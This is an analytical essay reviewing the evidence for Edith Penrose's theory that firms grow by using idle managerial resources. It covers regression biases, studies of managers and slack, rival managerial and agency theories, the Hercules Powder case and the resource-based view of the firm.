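These figures are only rough, because they assume that every firm has the same number of observations and that the other controls make no difference. Random growth explains none of the slowdown in either country if size means the number of staff at the end of the previous year, but it could explain all of it if size means the number at the start of that year. The replication has employment figures for both dates and defines size as the logarithm of the number of employees, which could refer to either date.

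The Dutch results for different groups of firms are consistent with a distortion from short records. Dividing the number of observations in each group by the number of firms gives this pattern:

| Dutch firms | Observations per firm | Coefficient of past organic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 2.8 | −0.539 |
| Small | 2.8 | −0.498 |
| Not high-growth | 3.7 | −0.498 |
| All | 4.2 | −0.440 |
| Old | 4.8 | −0.434 |
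| Large | 5.8 | −0.299 |
| High-growth | 7.1 | −0.406 |

The slowdown generally looks stronger when there are fewer years of data for each firm. This may also have a real cause, since young and small firms have fewer managers to spare. The coefficient is still about −0.4 for the high-growth firms, which have seven observations each, and this suggests that the distortion from short data series may not explain the whole slowdown.

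The replication's notes describe two modelling choices, but neither removes Nickell's distortion. Statistical tests led the team to prefer fixed effects to the main alternative, which assumes that permanent differences between firms are unrelated to the other variables. The team also allowed for past growth when calculating the total effect of acquisitions. The robustness checks changed the sample and the controls and gave coefficients between −0.380 and −0.469, but checks that keep the same kind of comparison tend to keep its bias.

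Both teams left out surviving firms with fewer than 20 employees in the final year, which may add to the problem. A surviving firm that started with ten employees is therefore in the data only if it at least doubled in size. If it grew slowly in one part of the period, it must have grown quickly in the other, which again makes fast and slow years seem to alternate.

*Re-examining And Extending Penrose’s Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007), an earlier version of the Swedish study, used a method that avoids Nickell's distortion. It examined how each firm's growth rate changed from one year to the next, using statistical stand-ins for past growth that should be unrelated to the current year's chance events. The sample was 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade as a whole. The coefficient was −0.634, with a standard error (a measure of imprecision) of 0.420, so the data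 were compatible with anything from an extremely strong slowdown to a slight speeding-up.

The 2007 paper relied instead on a narrower sample, the years in which a firm was growing. There the coefficient was −0.701 with a standard error of 0.243, which is statistically significant. Lockett and colleagues justified the choice by noting that Penrose's theory is about growing firms. But whether a firm grows this year is part of what the regression is meant to explain, and selecting years by their outcome can distort the result. The estimates for growth two and three years earlier, −0.691 and −0.672, were almost the same as for the previous year. If the cause were the time it takes to train managers, the effect should have weakened by then.

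Together, the Swedish and Dutch figures are weak evidence for the Penrose effect. They agree on its direction, but the most precise estimates come from a method that may make firms appear to slow down even if they don't. The method designed to avoid this problem gave an estimate too imprecise to be of much use. Re-analysing the Dutch data with the second method would help a good deal, because the large number of firms might make the estimate precise.

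### Tests that look at the managers

Other researchers have asked under what conditions firms slow down. If a shortage of managers limits growth, the slowdown should be worse where experienced managers are scarce or have harder work to do. These differences test Penrose's theory better than an average slowdown does, because there is no obvious reason why luck or statistical distortion would vary with the supply of managers.

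Tan and Mahoney studied 118 Japanese manufacturing investments made in the United States between 1978 and 1990, comparing each one's employment growth over its first three years with its growth over the next three. Employment rose by an average of 186% in the first period and 47% in the second, but new operations start small, so their percentage growth nearly always falls. The Penrose effect predicts that the fastest growers in the first period would grow more slowly than the others in the second. On average they didn't. The correlation between growth in the two periods was slightly positive, at 0.17, and not statistically significant.

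This comparison avoids Nickell's distortion because it uses only two periods and no firm averages. It has the opposite weakness, because a firm with a very good product tends to grow fast in both periods, which can hide a slowdown caused by overstretched managers.

The investments differed in the way Penrose's theory suggests. The parent companies sent Japanese managers, who already knew how the firm worked, to set up the American operations and train local staff. Fast growth tended to continue where these managers made up a larger share of the staff and to slow where there were few of them. Firms with longer experience at home also kept growing more easily, perhaps because they had more established routines to pass on. Slowdowns were more common in unpredictable industries, where recruits find it harder to learn from what happens. Experience in other foreign countries made no clear difference.

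These results are fragile because the study tests four conditions on 118 cases. The initial list had 324 investments, and missing data removed nearly two-thirds of them. When Tan and Mahoney tested all four conditions together, the result for Japanese managers weakened to 0.503 with a standard error of 0.320. Their earlier paper, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), also found the slowdown only under certain conditions. Rapid growth hurt later growth in industries that were highly unionised or global, or that relied heavily on knowledge that is hard to write down. All of these plausibly make a manager's job harder.

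When a chain opens its own shop, its managers have to run it, whereas a franchisee does much of that work for them. Tan and Mahoney cite studies by Thompson in 1994 and Shane in 1996, which found that American firms grew faster by franchising than by opening their own outlets. Penrose's theory predicts this, but franchisees usually bring money as well as management, so a lack of money could have held the other firms back.

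Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte studied the management boards of 91 large German companies, which made 5,848 expansions between 1985 and 2007, each a new majority stake in a subsidiary. They related each company's board in one three-year period to the rate at which the company added subsidiaries in the next three years. Companies expanded faster if their boards had grown, and also if their board members had served together for longer. One extra year of shared service was associated with a rate of expansion about 8% higher, so a company that would otherwise add 10 subsidiaries for every 100 it had would add nearly 11.

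Moving into unfamiliar products or culturally distant countries also predicted slower expansion afterwards. The number of earlier expansions did too, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for unfamiliarity. A company could apparently add many subsidiaries in businesses and countries it knew without slowing down much.

Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte interpret these results as support for Penrose. The result on shared service fits her argument especially well, since it concerns experience of working in a particular team and not just the number of managers. Cause and effect are harder to establish, because a company that plans to expand may appoint more board members in preparation. The plan would then explain both the larger board and the expansion. Their measure also tends to show a slowdown by construction, because it divides new subsidiaries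 by existing ones, so every expansion in the first period increases the denominator for the second.

Long service together isn't always an advantage. Chen, Kang and Butler (2018), in *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?*, found that listed Taiwanese manufacturers were more likely to slow down after fast growth if their top managers had similar education, jobs and lengths of service. Perhaps a team needs some people who know the firm well and others with experience of different firms. This is consistent with Penrose's theory, because managers with long shared experience are better at carrying out plans, while a mixed group may notice more opportunities.

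### Running out of customers instead of managers

A firm may slow down after fast growth for reasons unrelated to its managers. Suppose a bakery wins 40 of its town's 50 cafés as customers in one year. The next year it can win at most ten more, however much time its managers have. Penrose set such cases aside by assuming that opportunities for profitable growth were always available somewhere in the economy. That assumption was more plausible for manufacturers in the 1950s than it is for every firm today.

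Lockett and colleagues think Penrose's theory most needs to change in its explanation of why growth slows. They argue in their 2007 paper that firms take the nearest and easiest opportunities first, and that managers who have become good at one thing tend to look for more of the same. Later opportunities are then further away and more expensive to pursue. They therefore attribute the slowdown partly to a shortage of entrepreneurial services (noticing and proposing new things to do) and give less weight to a lack of trained people to carry out plans.

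Acquisitions should help separate the two explanations. If the bakery is short of managers' time, buying a pie maker should slow its growth at first, because its managers have to combine the two businesses. If it is short of opportunities, the pie maker's products and customers should help straight away. The Swedish result fits a shortage of opportunities, while the Dutch delay of about two years fits a shortage of time followed by new opportunities. Neither result is decisive, because a pie maker also brings its own managers, and firms often buy others when they already expect to grow.

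The study of German boards gives some evidence that exhausted demand is not the only cause of slowdowns. Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte found that it was moves into new countries and products that slowed companies down. If companies had slowed because they ran out of customers, the worst slowdowns should have followed expansion in familiar markets, and moves into new ones should have helped. In the Dutch data, the slowdown also remained after the researchers controlled for new firms, closures and innovation in each firm's industry and region. Those controls capture how a whole industry was doing, but not whether a particular firm had run out of customers.

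A temporary contract can produce the same figures without a shortage of either kind. A firm that hires 20 people to carry out a one-year contract and then lets them go shows fast growth followed by shrinkage, even if its managers were never under strain and it sought no further work.

Records of managers' time and of unfilled orders would help distinguish these cases. If a bakery's growth slows while it is turning customers away because its managers are overworked, Penrose's limit is the likely reason. A bakery whose managers have spare time but no new orders has a different problem, but its annual employee counts could be the same.

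## Does the theory need a firm that wants to grow?

Unused managerial time makes expansion less expensive, but a firm still needs a motive to expand. Penrose assumed that this motive is profit, writing that "a desire to increase total long-run profits" generally controls firms' financial and investment decisions. A firm with unused services can make more profit by finding work for them, so it may grow even if nobody in it cares about size. Pitelis compares her theory with Cyert and March's and argues that the profit motive is essential to hers. Without that motive, managers would have no reason to apply idle resources to anything new.

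### Profit that stays in the firm

In a passage that Pitelis cites, Penrose wrote that firms want profit "for the sake of the firm itself" and to make more profit by expanding. Kor and Mahoney note that she thought firms would pay shareholders the dividends they expect and use the rest of the profit to finance growth. She concluded that it hardly matters whether one calls growth or profit the aim of a firm's investment, because each leads to the other.

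It does matter when the owner has other uses for the money. Suppose the bakery has £25,000 of profit and could buy a delivery van that would earn 4% a year, or £1,000. The owner has a mortgage at 6%, so using the money to pay off part of it would save her £1,500 a year. She buys the van if she wants the bakery's own profit to be as high as possible, but if she wants to be as rich as possible herself, she pays down the mortgage and the bakery stays the same size.

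Penrose's theory therefore requires people who want profit and prefer to keep it in the firm. This preference favours growth, but it is weaker than a wish to be large, because new investment still has to earn something.

Penrose thought that salaried managers could care about profit that belongs to shareholders because power, social standing and "the mere love of the game" mattered to them too. She was mainly interested in managers who take pride in improving a product, cutting its cost or winning customers' goodwill. She also described "empire-builders", but saw them as financial operators whose collections of companies had little in common with an industrial firm.

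### When idle hours turn into pies

The pies in the earlier example would bring in £110 a day and add £60 a day to the bakery's costs, so the bakery would earn £50 a day from managerial hours that now go to waste. It will start making pies only if someone gains from the extra output and someone looks for new uses for the hours. The pies must also be likely to bring in more than they cost, and selling the hours or no longer paying for them must not be more profitable than making pies.

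Suppose first that the two managers earn fixed salaries and the owner, who lives abroad, takes all the profit. The pies would mean 32 hours a week of harder work for the same pay, so the managers may well keep the idea to themselves and go home early. A charity that runs a bakery only to supply a school has even less reason to expand. If its managers get faster, it can deliver the same bread with fewer paid hours.

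A manager can have a reason to pursue a new project without being the one who gets the profit. A share of the money it brings in, the prospect of promotion or enjoyment of the work could each be enough.

If instead the managers would gain but nobody looks for new activities, the hours disappear into slower work, as overlooked hours often do. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, lists reasons why firms might earn less than they could, including that junior staff avoid suggesting improvements that would disturb their superiors' routines. Penrose called enterprising management a necessary but not sufficient condition for continued growth. She had in mind imagination, a sense of timing and the ability to inspire confidence in investors. Because of that last ability, she didn't regard a shortage of capital as a barrier in itself. Sometimes an outsider suggests the new activity, for example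 when a café owner walks in and asks for pies.

The bakery might also have a better option than using the hours itself. It pays £100 a day for managerial time that it doesn't use. If it could stop paying for that time, it would save twice what the pies would earn. If a neighbour offered £70 a day for the oven in the afternoons, the owner would do better to rent it out. A firm that seeks profit will sell, lease or dismiss its spare resources when that pays more than expansion, and if it dismissed managers, it would shrink.

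The economist David Teece (1982), in *Towards An Economic Theory Of The Multiproduct Firm*, argued that profit-seeking firms diversify into new products because the services of specialised assets are costly to trade in markets. Oven time is fairly easy to rent out, because the neighbour can inspect the oven and pay by the hour. The assistant manager's knowledge of which cafés pay on time would be much harder to sell. A caterer cannot tell what the information is worth before hearing it, and has no need to buy it afterwards. The assistant manager also couldn't write down everything she knows about dealing with these customers. The bakery can still use her knowledge to sell pies, and using it may be the only way to earn anything from it.

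A more precise version of Penrose's argument is that idle resources should lead to expansion mainly when they are hard to trade, as managers' experience usually is. If a bakery with an idle oven could easily rent it out, the bakery should be less likely to start selling pies.

Cash is the easiest resource for a firm to pass on to its shareholders, because they can spend it on whatever they like. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) notes that firms at the stage of distributing cash dominate the public stock markets by both value and earnings. Large firms evidently do not put all their spare money into growth.

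Finally, if the pies would bring in only £55 a day, the bakery would lose £5 a day by making them, and a profit-seeking owner would leave her managers' spare hours unused. She might do the same if the pies were profitable but the hours were worth more in reserve, perhaps because one manager is often ill and the supermarket would cancel its contract after two late deliveries.

### Managers who want size

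From the late 1950s, several economists proposed that managers pursue their own aims when shareholders leave them alone. Machlup's survey covers the main versions. William Baumol supposed that managers want the highest sales they can get while earning enough profit to satisfy shareholders. Oliver Williamson supposed that they also value having a large staff and perks such as company cars.

Consider a bakery chain whose shareholders complain only if weekly profit falls below £15,000:

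| Shops | Weekly sales | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| 12 | £115,000 | £22,000 |
| 14 | £127,000 | £20,000 |
| 16 | £136,000 | £15,000 |
| 18 | £142,000 | £7,000 |

A manager who wants profit runs 12 shops, while Baumol's manager runs 16. In a simple version of Williamson's theory, the manager runs 12 and spends £7,000, the profit above what shareholders require, on assistants and cars.

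Now suppose the rent on the head office rises by £5,000 a week, which reduces profit by that amount however many shops there are. Twelve shops are still the most profitable number, so the profit-seeker changes nothing. Baumol's manager has to close two of the 16 shops, because keeping them all would leave a profit of only £10,000. Williamson's manager keeps 12 shops but has just £2,000 left for extras.

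A tax on profit would also help identify Williamson's manager. An assistant who costs £1,000 reduces profit after tax by £800 at a tax rate of 20%, but by only £500 at a rate of 50%. As Machlup points out, a higher tax therefore encourages managers to spend more on things the firm doesn't need.

Marris's managers want fast growth. Their firm needs profit to pay for it, but growing faster lowers the return on capital. Suppose the firm can finance 80p of new investment for each pound of profit. If it grows by 8% a year, it earns 18% on its capital, which could finance growth of 14.4%. If it grows by 12%, it earns 15%, which finances 12% and no more. Shareholders might prefer 8%, but Marris's managers choose 12%, provided that the lower return doesn't depress the share price so far that someone buys the firm and replaces them.

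None of these managers needs unused services as a reason to expand, although idle hours would make expansion cheaper. According to Langlois, managerial theorists took from Penrose only her argument that management limits the pace of growth. In her theory, spare resources change what is profitable, whereas in the managerial theories, managers with enough freedom expand past the most profitable point even if everyone in the firm is busy.

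Machlup thought that managers have this freedom only when newcomers are unlikely to enter the industry and no existing rival is expanding at the firm's expense. Otherwise, a firm that earns less than the highest possible profit soon earns too little. He also noted that salaried managers might pursue profit more single-mindedly than rich owners, who can afford to indulge themselves.

### Too much cash

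Pitelis describes the managerial theories as only a footnote in the history of mainstream economics, but the conflict they describe between managers and shareholders became a central topic in finance. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that the two groups disagree about how big a firm should be and how much cash it should pay out. The disagreement is worst in firms with large free cash flow, meaning cash beyond what they can invest profitably. Managers may spend this surplus on growth that earns less than shareholders could get elsewhere. His main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s, when companies kept spending heavily on exploration and bought businesses in other industries despite poor returns. He recommended debt as a partial remedy, because a firm that owes interest has to pay out cash that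 its managers might otherwise waste.

The bakery's van is a small example of the spending Jensen objected to, since it earns 4% when the owner could save 6%. Penrose treated retaining profit as normal, and her theory gives little protection against such spending. She could largely ignore the problem because she assumed that profitable opportunities are always open somewhere in the economy, whereas Jensen was concerned with firms that have run out of them.

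The two theories also start from different spare resources, cash in Jensen's and managers' time in Penrose's. A firm with plenty of cash and overworked managers has a reason to expand in Jensen's theory, but in Penrose's it lacks the people to do it well. A firm whose managers have time but little cash has a reason to expand only in Penrose's theory.

### Slack that stays where it is

Cyert and March see a firm as a coalition of groups that want different things. At the bakery, the bakers want a new mixer, the drivers want another van and the owner wants to take more money home. They have to fight over money when it is tight, but when there is some to spare, each group can have part of what it wants and nobody needs to decide whose claim is best. Cyert and March wrote of "a muting of problems of scarcity". In a bad year, the bakery can postpone buying the mixer before it has to cut the bread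 round. The firm therefore has a reason to keep spare money even when it pays for no expansion.

Cyert and March also doubted that people look for new activities all the time. They thought a firm searches mainly when it has a problem, such as a missed sales target, so they expected unsuccessful firms to innovate more. The evidence available to them didn't support that prediction. They then suggested that successful firms innovate by a different route, because slack can fund a powerful group's favourite project. In the bakery, a pastry cook with enough influence may get to make his pies whether or not they are profitable.

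Penrose left such conflicts out of her theory. Pitelis combines the two approaches and suggests that a firm's use of slack depends on its internal relations and its competition. The firm is likely to use slack for innovation if its groups cooperate and its rivals are strong, and for containing conflict if its groups disagree and its rivals are weak. A firm that is doing well but sees few opportunities may instead spend on defending its market position.

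### How to tell the explanations apart

Growing firms with spare resources fit most of these theories, so cases where only one resource changes are more informative. For example, new scheduling software might free managers' time, or a legal settlement might bring in cash while the managers stay as busy as before.

| What people in the firm want | If managers gain spare hours | If the firm gains spare cash |
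|---|---|---|
| Profit kept in the firm (Penrose) | Profitable new activities close to what they know | Little extra growth until managers have time |
| Size or growth (Baumol, Marris) | Expansion beyond the most profitable point | Expansion beyond the most profitable point |
| Staff and perks (Williamson) | Easier work, with no cut in staff | More staff and better perks |
| Control of surplus cash (Jensen) | Little change | Growth with poor returns |
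| Peace between groups (Cyert and March) | Easier work and some favourite projects | Larger budgets all round, cut back in a bad year |

Only Penrose's theory predicts both that managers' spare hours matter much more than spare cash and that the new activities earn a good return. Both parts are necessary because a manager who wants a bigger firm could use spare hours to open unprofitable shops. Returns are useful evidence only across many projects, because a manager who wants profit will sometimes choose an unprofitable product.

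Tougher competition would be a poor test between Penrose's theory and Baumol's, because both would predict slower growth. It takes away the freedom that managers need to pursue growth in Baumol's theory, but it also keeps them busy matching rivals' products, which leaves them fewer spare hours in Penrose's.

These motives can also coexist. A manager may like both the profit from a new shop and the larger office that comes with it, so a study can at best estimate how much each matters.

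### Could the claim be false?

If a firm has idle managers and fails to grow, a supporter of Penrose can always say that it lacked enterprise. Penrose gave this defence some encouragement when she wrote that people often wrongly blame demand for a failure to grow when the cause is "the limited nature of entrepreneurial resources". Since she assumed that good opportunities always exist somewhere, her theory leaves few other explanations for why a firm with idle managers would stagnate. But if growth is the only evidence of enterprise, the statement that idle resources make enterprising firms grow cannot be false.

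The rival theories have similar defences. If managers don't expand their firm, a supporter of Baumol can say that competition was too strong. Machlup called competition effective when it keeps pushing profits down to the lowest tolerable level, and he acknowledged that this defines effective competition by its result. He was harsher about theories in which firms want only satisfactory profits. He argued that if borrowing becomes cheaper when every firm is already satisfied, these theories don't predict what any firm will do.

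Researchers could assess enterprise before the growth happens. They might ask who in each bakery is responsible for finding new business, how many proposals that person made last year and what became of them. If enterprising bakeries with idle managers then grow no faster than equally enterprising ones with busy managers, that would be evidence against Penrose's claim. Past growth would be a poor measure of enterprise, because a firm may have grown for other reasons.

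An experiment could test Penrose's theory without measuring how enterprising each firm is, if it changed only the amount of idle time managers have. Machlup used similar reasoning to answer critics who called his own theory a tautology because, if firms act on whatever their managers believe, it fits anything they do. He replied that the theory predicts how firms respond to a change, and that the direction of the response usually doesn't depend on whether their earlier beliefs were correct.

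Suppose researchers choose 200 of 400 bakeries at random and give them software that frees a day of managers' time each week. Both groups should contain about the same share of enterprising owners. If the bakeries with the software have grown no faster after three years, a supporter could say that all 400 lacked enterprise, but the theory would then apply to none of these ordinary firms and explain little about growth in general. If they have grown faster, the returns on their new activities would help to show whether the managers wanted profit or size.

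## Do idle resources in fact lead firms to expand?

Most of the evidence on this question is less tidy than a large experiment would be. It starts with Penrose's case study of the Hercules Powder Company, where she spent six weeks in the summer of 1954 with the full cooperation of the staff. She meant to include the study in her book but left it out to save space, and published it as an article a year after the book.

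### From dynamite to ice cream

Penrose (1960), in *The Growth of the Firm*, traces Hercules to an antitrust case. In 1912 American courts broke up DuPont, which dominated the explosives business, and one of the pieces became Hercules. It began with a thousand employees and nine plants, and made only black powder and dynamite. By 1951 explosives had fallen to 18% of its sales, and by 1956 it had more than 11,000 employees.

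When the First World War ended, demand for explosives fell so sharply that Hercules had far more plant, staff and money than its business could use. One of its raw materials, a treated cotton fibre called nitrocellulose, was also useful in lacquers and film. Hercules developed a version for those uses and was well established in the market by 1923. Annual output of this version rose from 100,000 pounds in 1918 to 28 million in 1944, and carmakers were the biggest buyers.

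Managers didn't think this would be enough to occupy everyone. In 1919 they set up a research department to look for other products, and it chose rosin, turpentine and pine oil, which Hercules could extract from the stumps of felled pines. The firm knew the relevant chemistry and could blast out the stumps with its own dynamite. Managers also expected a shortage of rosin from living trees to keep prices high. But new trees grew, prices fell and the business lost money for many years. Hercules nearly gave it up before its chemists found ways to turn rosin into ingredients for paint and other products.

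These episodes fit Penrose's theory, but the timing raises a doubt. Hercules was already experimenting with new uses for nitrocellulose in 1917, before demand for explosives collapsed, so idle plant can't have been why it started. A collapse in demand also costs a firm income as well as leaving its staff idle. Cyert and March thought firms search for new activities mainly when they have a problem, so they too would have expected Hercules to look for new products.

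The cellulose gum also began as a response to a problem, the wartime loss of a lubricant. Idle knowledge mattered more afterwards, when Hercules advertised for other uses. Manufacturers used the gum in ice cream, toothpaste and crayons. Oil drillers added it to drilling mud, a use nobody at Hercules had anticipated. Penrose thought the gum an almost perfect example of a firm creating demand because it wanted a use for its resources.

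Two smaller episodes are more informative, because a shortage of materials left resources idle while customers still wanted the product. During the Second World War, Hercules couldn't get enough rubber to make an ingredient for protective paints. To keep its plant in use, it made a related chemical from paraffin instead. When rubber became available again, it made both.

The other episode involved the staff of a Virginia plant where Hercules purified cotton fibre. The plant's fibre supply depended partly on the size of the cotton crop, and by the mid-1950s it had been too small for several years to keep the staff fully employed. Hercules looked for other work for them and in 1956 bought the Huron Milling Company, which made food flavourings from wheat flour. Penrose called the staff's spare time "unused services" and gave it as the main reason for the purchase. Hercules also wanted to learn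 more about food chemistry, and Huron's owners wanted to retire.

### Idle managers at a firm that grew slowly

Hercules's overall growth fits the theory less easily. Penrose judged that its managers and technical staff had "rarely been fully used", yet its fixed assets grew by only a little over 5% a year. That was faster than American industry as a whole but slower than some firms in related fields.

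Executives at Hercules disagreed about what was limiting the company's growth. Many, especially the junior ones, blamed its reluctance to raise money from outside. A senior executive replied that Hercules would borrow if it found enough profitable opportunities, and that its wartime record showed its people could do much more. Another senior executive disagreed and thought the company was short of people.

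Penrose concluded that Hercules lacked experience in particular fields. It preferred to build its own research in a new branch of chemistry before investing in production, so it was late to enter petrochemicals. In fields it knew well, it expanded about as quickly as technology and markets allowed. A firm can therefore have managers with time to spare and still lack people with the experience it needs to expand into a new field.

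This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the prediction that idle managers lead to growth. An outsider would have to know which fields the managers understood and how cautious they were before predicting anything. Penrose inferred both partly from what Hercules had chosen to do, which brings back the problem of measuring enterprise by its results.

Spare staff can also keep a poor business going. Hercules made casein, a milk protein used in paper, for about twenty years. When cheap imports made it unprofitable, the firm tried to develop a substitute, partly because it wanted to use its sales team. It closed the casein business in 1953 and was still looking for a substitute a few years later.

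The case can't serve as a test of the theory, because Penrose designed it as an illustration. *Knowledge Creation in the Learning Firm* argues that she wrote the book to make sense of what she had seen at Hercules. If so, the theory came partly from the company's history, and the two were bound to fit fairly well.

Hercules's later history is useful evidence because Penrose couldn't have built it into her argument. According to *How Financialization Destroyed Hercules Powder Co*, the firm kept and reinvested its profits for more than six decades, then began buying back its own shares on a large scale in the late 1980s. *Hercules, 1912-2007* connects this change with paying top managers in shares and making shareholder value a main aim. The company cut its workforce, and Ashland, another chemicals firm, bought it in 2008. The change fits the argument that spare resources lead to expansion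 only if the people in charge want to keep profit in the firm. But Hercules's markets had also changed since the 1950s, and good opportunities may have become harder to find.

### Chandler's large firms

Alfred Chandler's business histories cover many more companies. His *Strategy and Structure* (1962) describes how firms such as General Motors and DuPont reorganised into divisions, each with its own managers, as they entered new lines of business. Langlois reports that Chandler learned of Penrose's book only when his own was nearly ready for publication, and that he thought his evidence supported her theory. Lazonick adds that Penrose hadn't known of Chandler's work either. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than if one had followed the other.

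Chandler later remarked in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that units running at unequal capacity put constant pressure on a company to grow, but this remark is less independent because he cites Penrose in support. He also recognised there that large firms sometimes entered new businesses for defensive reasons. Growth of that kind doesn't require idle resources, so diversification alone doesn't show that Penrose's explanation applies.

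Penrose and Chandler also drew on overlapping evidence. Hercules had once been part of DuPont, and both concentrated on American companies that had survived and become large. Suppose there were 1,000 manufacturers in 1920 and 900 had managers with time to spare. If one firm in twenty became large regardless of how busy its managers were, 50 firms would become large, and 45 of them would have started with idle managers. A historian who studied only those 50 might conclude that idle managers had made them grow.

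Penrose believed that every firm has some unused services, so a useful test would compare firms that have many with firms that have few, including firms that stayed small or failed.

### Spare money in Swedish firms

Bradley, Wiklund and Shepherd (2011), in *Swinging a Double-Edged Sword*, studied 1,076 Swedish firms drawn from a sample of businesses with 10 to 249 employees. They measured slack as working capital beyond immediate needs, meaning cash, stock and money owed by customers, minus unpaid bills. A year later they surveyed chief executives about how their firms were run, then followed sales up to 2000.

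The researchers expected slack to give managers the means and a reason to expand, but thought it might also make them complacent. Firms with more slack increased their sales more, and adding slack to the statistical model raised the explained share of variation in growth from 3.5% to 48.7%. But these firms also scored lower on five of six scales of entrepreneurial management. Higher scores on three of those five scales predicted higher growth, so slack could reduce growth indirectly by lowering those scores.

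The indirect effect is the product of two coefficients, one for slack's effect on the scale and one for the scale's effect on growth:

| Scale | Slack's effect on the scale | The scale's effect on growth | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding staff for the value they add | −0.005 | 0.178 | −0.0009 |
| Aiming for fast growth | −0.007 | 0.196 | −0.0014 |
| Having more ideas than resources | −0.014 | 0.112 | −0.0016 |

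Together these come to about −0.004, compared with a direct effect of +0.599. Slack may well make managers complacent, but in these figures the loss is less than 1% of the direct gain.

The direct effect is harder to interpret than its size suggests because Bradley and colleagues measured both slack and sales growth in money rather than percentages. Suppose a bakery with £1 million of sales has £100,000 of spare working capital, and a chain a hundred times larger has £10 million. If both grow by 10%, the bakery adds £100,000 of sales and the chain adds £10 million. Slack would be associated with growth in the regression even though the two businesses grew at the same rate.

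The team tried to allow for this by controlling for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. But the correlation between fixed assets and slack was only 0.003, so this control could have removed very little of the problem. They got similar results when they measured size by the logarithm of the number of employees and when they used a method less sensitive to extreme cases. These checks make it less likely that a few very large firms produced the result. But they don't rule out firm size as an explanation, because a larger firm will still usually add more sales in kronor than a smaller one growing at the same rate.

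Growth might also cause slack. A bakery that expects a supermarket contract may buy flour and packaging in advance, and one that is already growing will have more customers who owe it money. Both increase measured slack before the later sales arrive. Growth can also use up cash, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is. Bradley and colleagues measured slack before growth to reduce these problems, but they acknowledge they couldn't rule out reverse causation.

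Even if spare money reliably led firms to expand, that would be weak evidence that spare managers do. The Swedish result fits Jensen's account of surplus cash at least as well as Penrose's theory. The study didn't measure the returns on the added sales, which could have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The study's closest measure of idle staff was salaries as a share of sales, compared with the average for the firm's industry. Its coefficient was 0.026 with a standard error of 0.037, so the team found no clear relationship with growth. This is weak evidence against Penrose because the measure is a poor one for idle managers. A bakery's wage bill may be high relative to its sales because it employs skilled bakers or because its bread isn't selling.

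### Does the kind of resource predict the kind of expansion?

Penrose also claimed that unused services influence which businesses a firm enters. In 1988 the management scholars Cynthia Montgomery and Birger Wernerfelt argued that firms take spare resources into the closest markets first, because the resources are worth less in distant ones. They therefore expected widely diversified firms to earn less from their resources on average, and found that such firms tended to have a lower stock-market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets.

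Wernerfelt and Sayan Chatterjee followed this in 1991 with a study of which resources went with which kinds of diversification. Firms with plentiful physical resources and most kinds of knowledge tended to enter related industries, while firms with plenty of their own cash were more likely to enter unrelated ones. One would expect this if a firm can spend cash anywhere but can use an oven or knowledge of pastry only in certain businesses.

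These results support Penrose's claim about the direction of growth more than her claim about its cause. Researchers usually infer a firm's knowledge from its spending on research or advertising, which doesn't show whether any of that knowledge is idle. A bakery whose pastry cooks are busy all day could still expand into pies rather than shoes.

### Why accounts miss managers' spare time

A bakery pays its managers the same whether they are busy or not. If they have time to spare, its accounts look the same as those of another bakery with equal sales and wages whose managers are busy with awkward customers. A researcher who estimated spare managerial time by comparing salaries with sales would get the same result for both.

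The accounts also don't record learning, which is what Penrose's claim of a permanent surplus depends on most. When the assistant manager gets faster at the rota, neither her salary nor the bakery's sales change.

Work diaries would be a better measure of managers' idle time, especially if they recorded tasks that managers could postpone or delegate. Managers may not be honest about their idle hours, so researchers could check the diaries against calendars and records of completed work. Researchers would also need to collect the diaries before the firm decided to expand, because planning a new shop quickly uses up the spare time that allowed managers to take it on.

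### What would a clean test look like?

Testing whether idle managers lead firms to expand would require an event that frees managers' time in some firms but not in similar ones, without changing demand or giving the firms more cash. The firms would also have to keep those managers on the payroll.

The cotton shortage at Hercules is close to a natural experiment for a single firm, because it was caused by the weather and not by the company's ambitions. Researchers could look for many firms in the same position, such as food processors after a bad harvest. Their staff would have less to do, but the firms would also lose income, which might limit their expansion or force them to look for other business.

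Two studies from 2013 avoid some of these problems, although neither was designed to test Penrose. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free management consulting for a randomly chosen group of large Indian textile firms. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants than the others. Better records allowed owners to delegate more decisions, so their lack of time may have limited growth before. But the advice also reduced waste and improved quality, and the firms may have expanded because their factories had become more profitable.

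Xavier Giroud found that when new airline routes shortened the journey between American companies' headquarters and their factories, investment at those factories rose by 8% to 9%. A shorter flight saves managers time, but it also makes one factory easier to supervise, so the company may move money there from its other sites. In a later study, Giroud and Holger Mueller found that companies short of money moved it in this way, and their other factories lost about as much investment as the better-connected one gained. In companies with easier access to money, the other factories lost nothing, so total investment rose.

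This last result is encouraging for Penrose because it suggests that saving managers' time can lead a firm to expand when it has the money to do so. But the result concerns factories the companies already owned, and her theory also covers new activities. Neither study recorded what managers did with the hours they saved, and no published test seems to meet all the conditions above. The experiment with scheduling software would come closer if the researchers also collected work diaries and gave the other bakeries as much money as the software saved.

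## What did resource-based theories keep of Penrose, and what did they drop?

Penrose became prominent only after she retired in 1984, and mostly among business strategy researchers. She had asked why firms grow, but these researchers mainly wanted to know why some firms stay more profitable than their rivals. Their theories make up the resource-based view, which explains a firm's success by the resources it holds.

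### From products to resources

In the early 1980s, the leading approach to strategy concentrated on markets. Langlois traces it to Michael Porter, who turned the methods economists used in antitrust cases into advice for managers. Antitrust economists studied how firms keep newcomers out of a market, and Porter showed managers how to do it. But American firms were losing ground to Japanese firms that made better goods at lower cost, and a strong market position was little help against them.

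Wernerfelt (1984), in *A Resource-Based View of the Firm*, proposed starting from a firm's resources rather than its products. He called resources and products "two sides of the same coin", because most products need several resources and most resources can go into several products. He credited Penrose with the idea of a firm as a broad set of resources. Teece told Langlois that his own citation of Penrose had drawn Wernerfelt's attention to her book.

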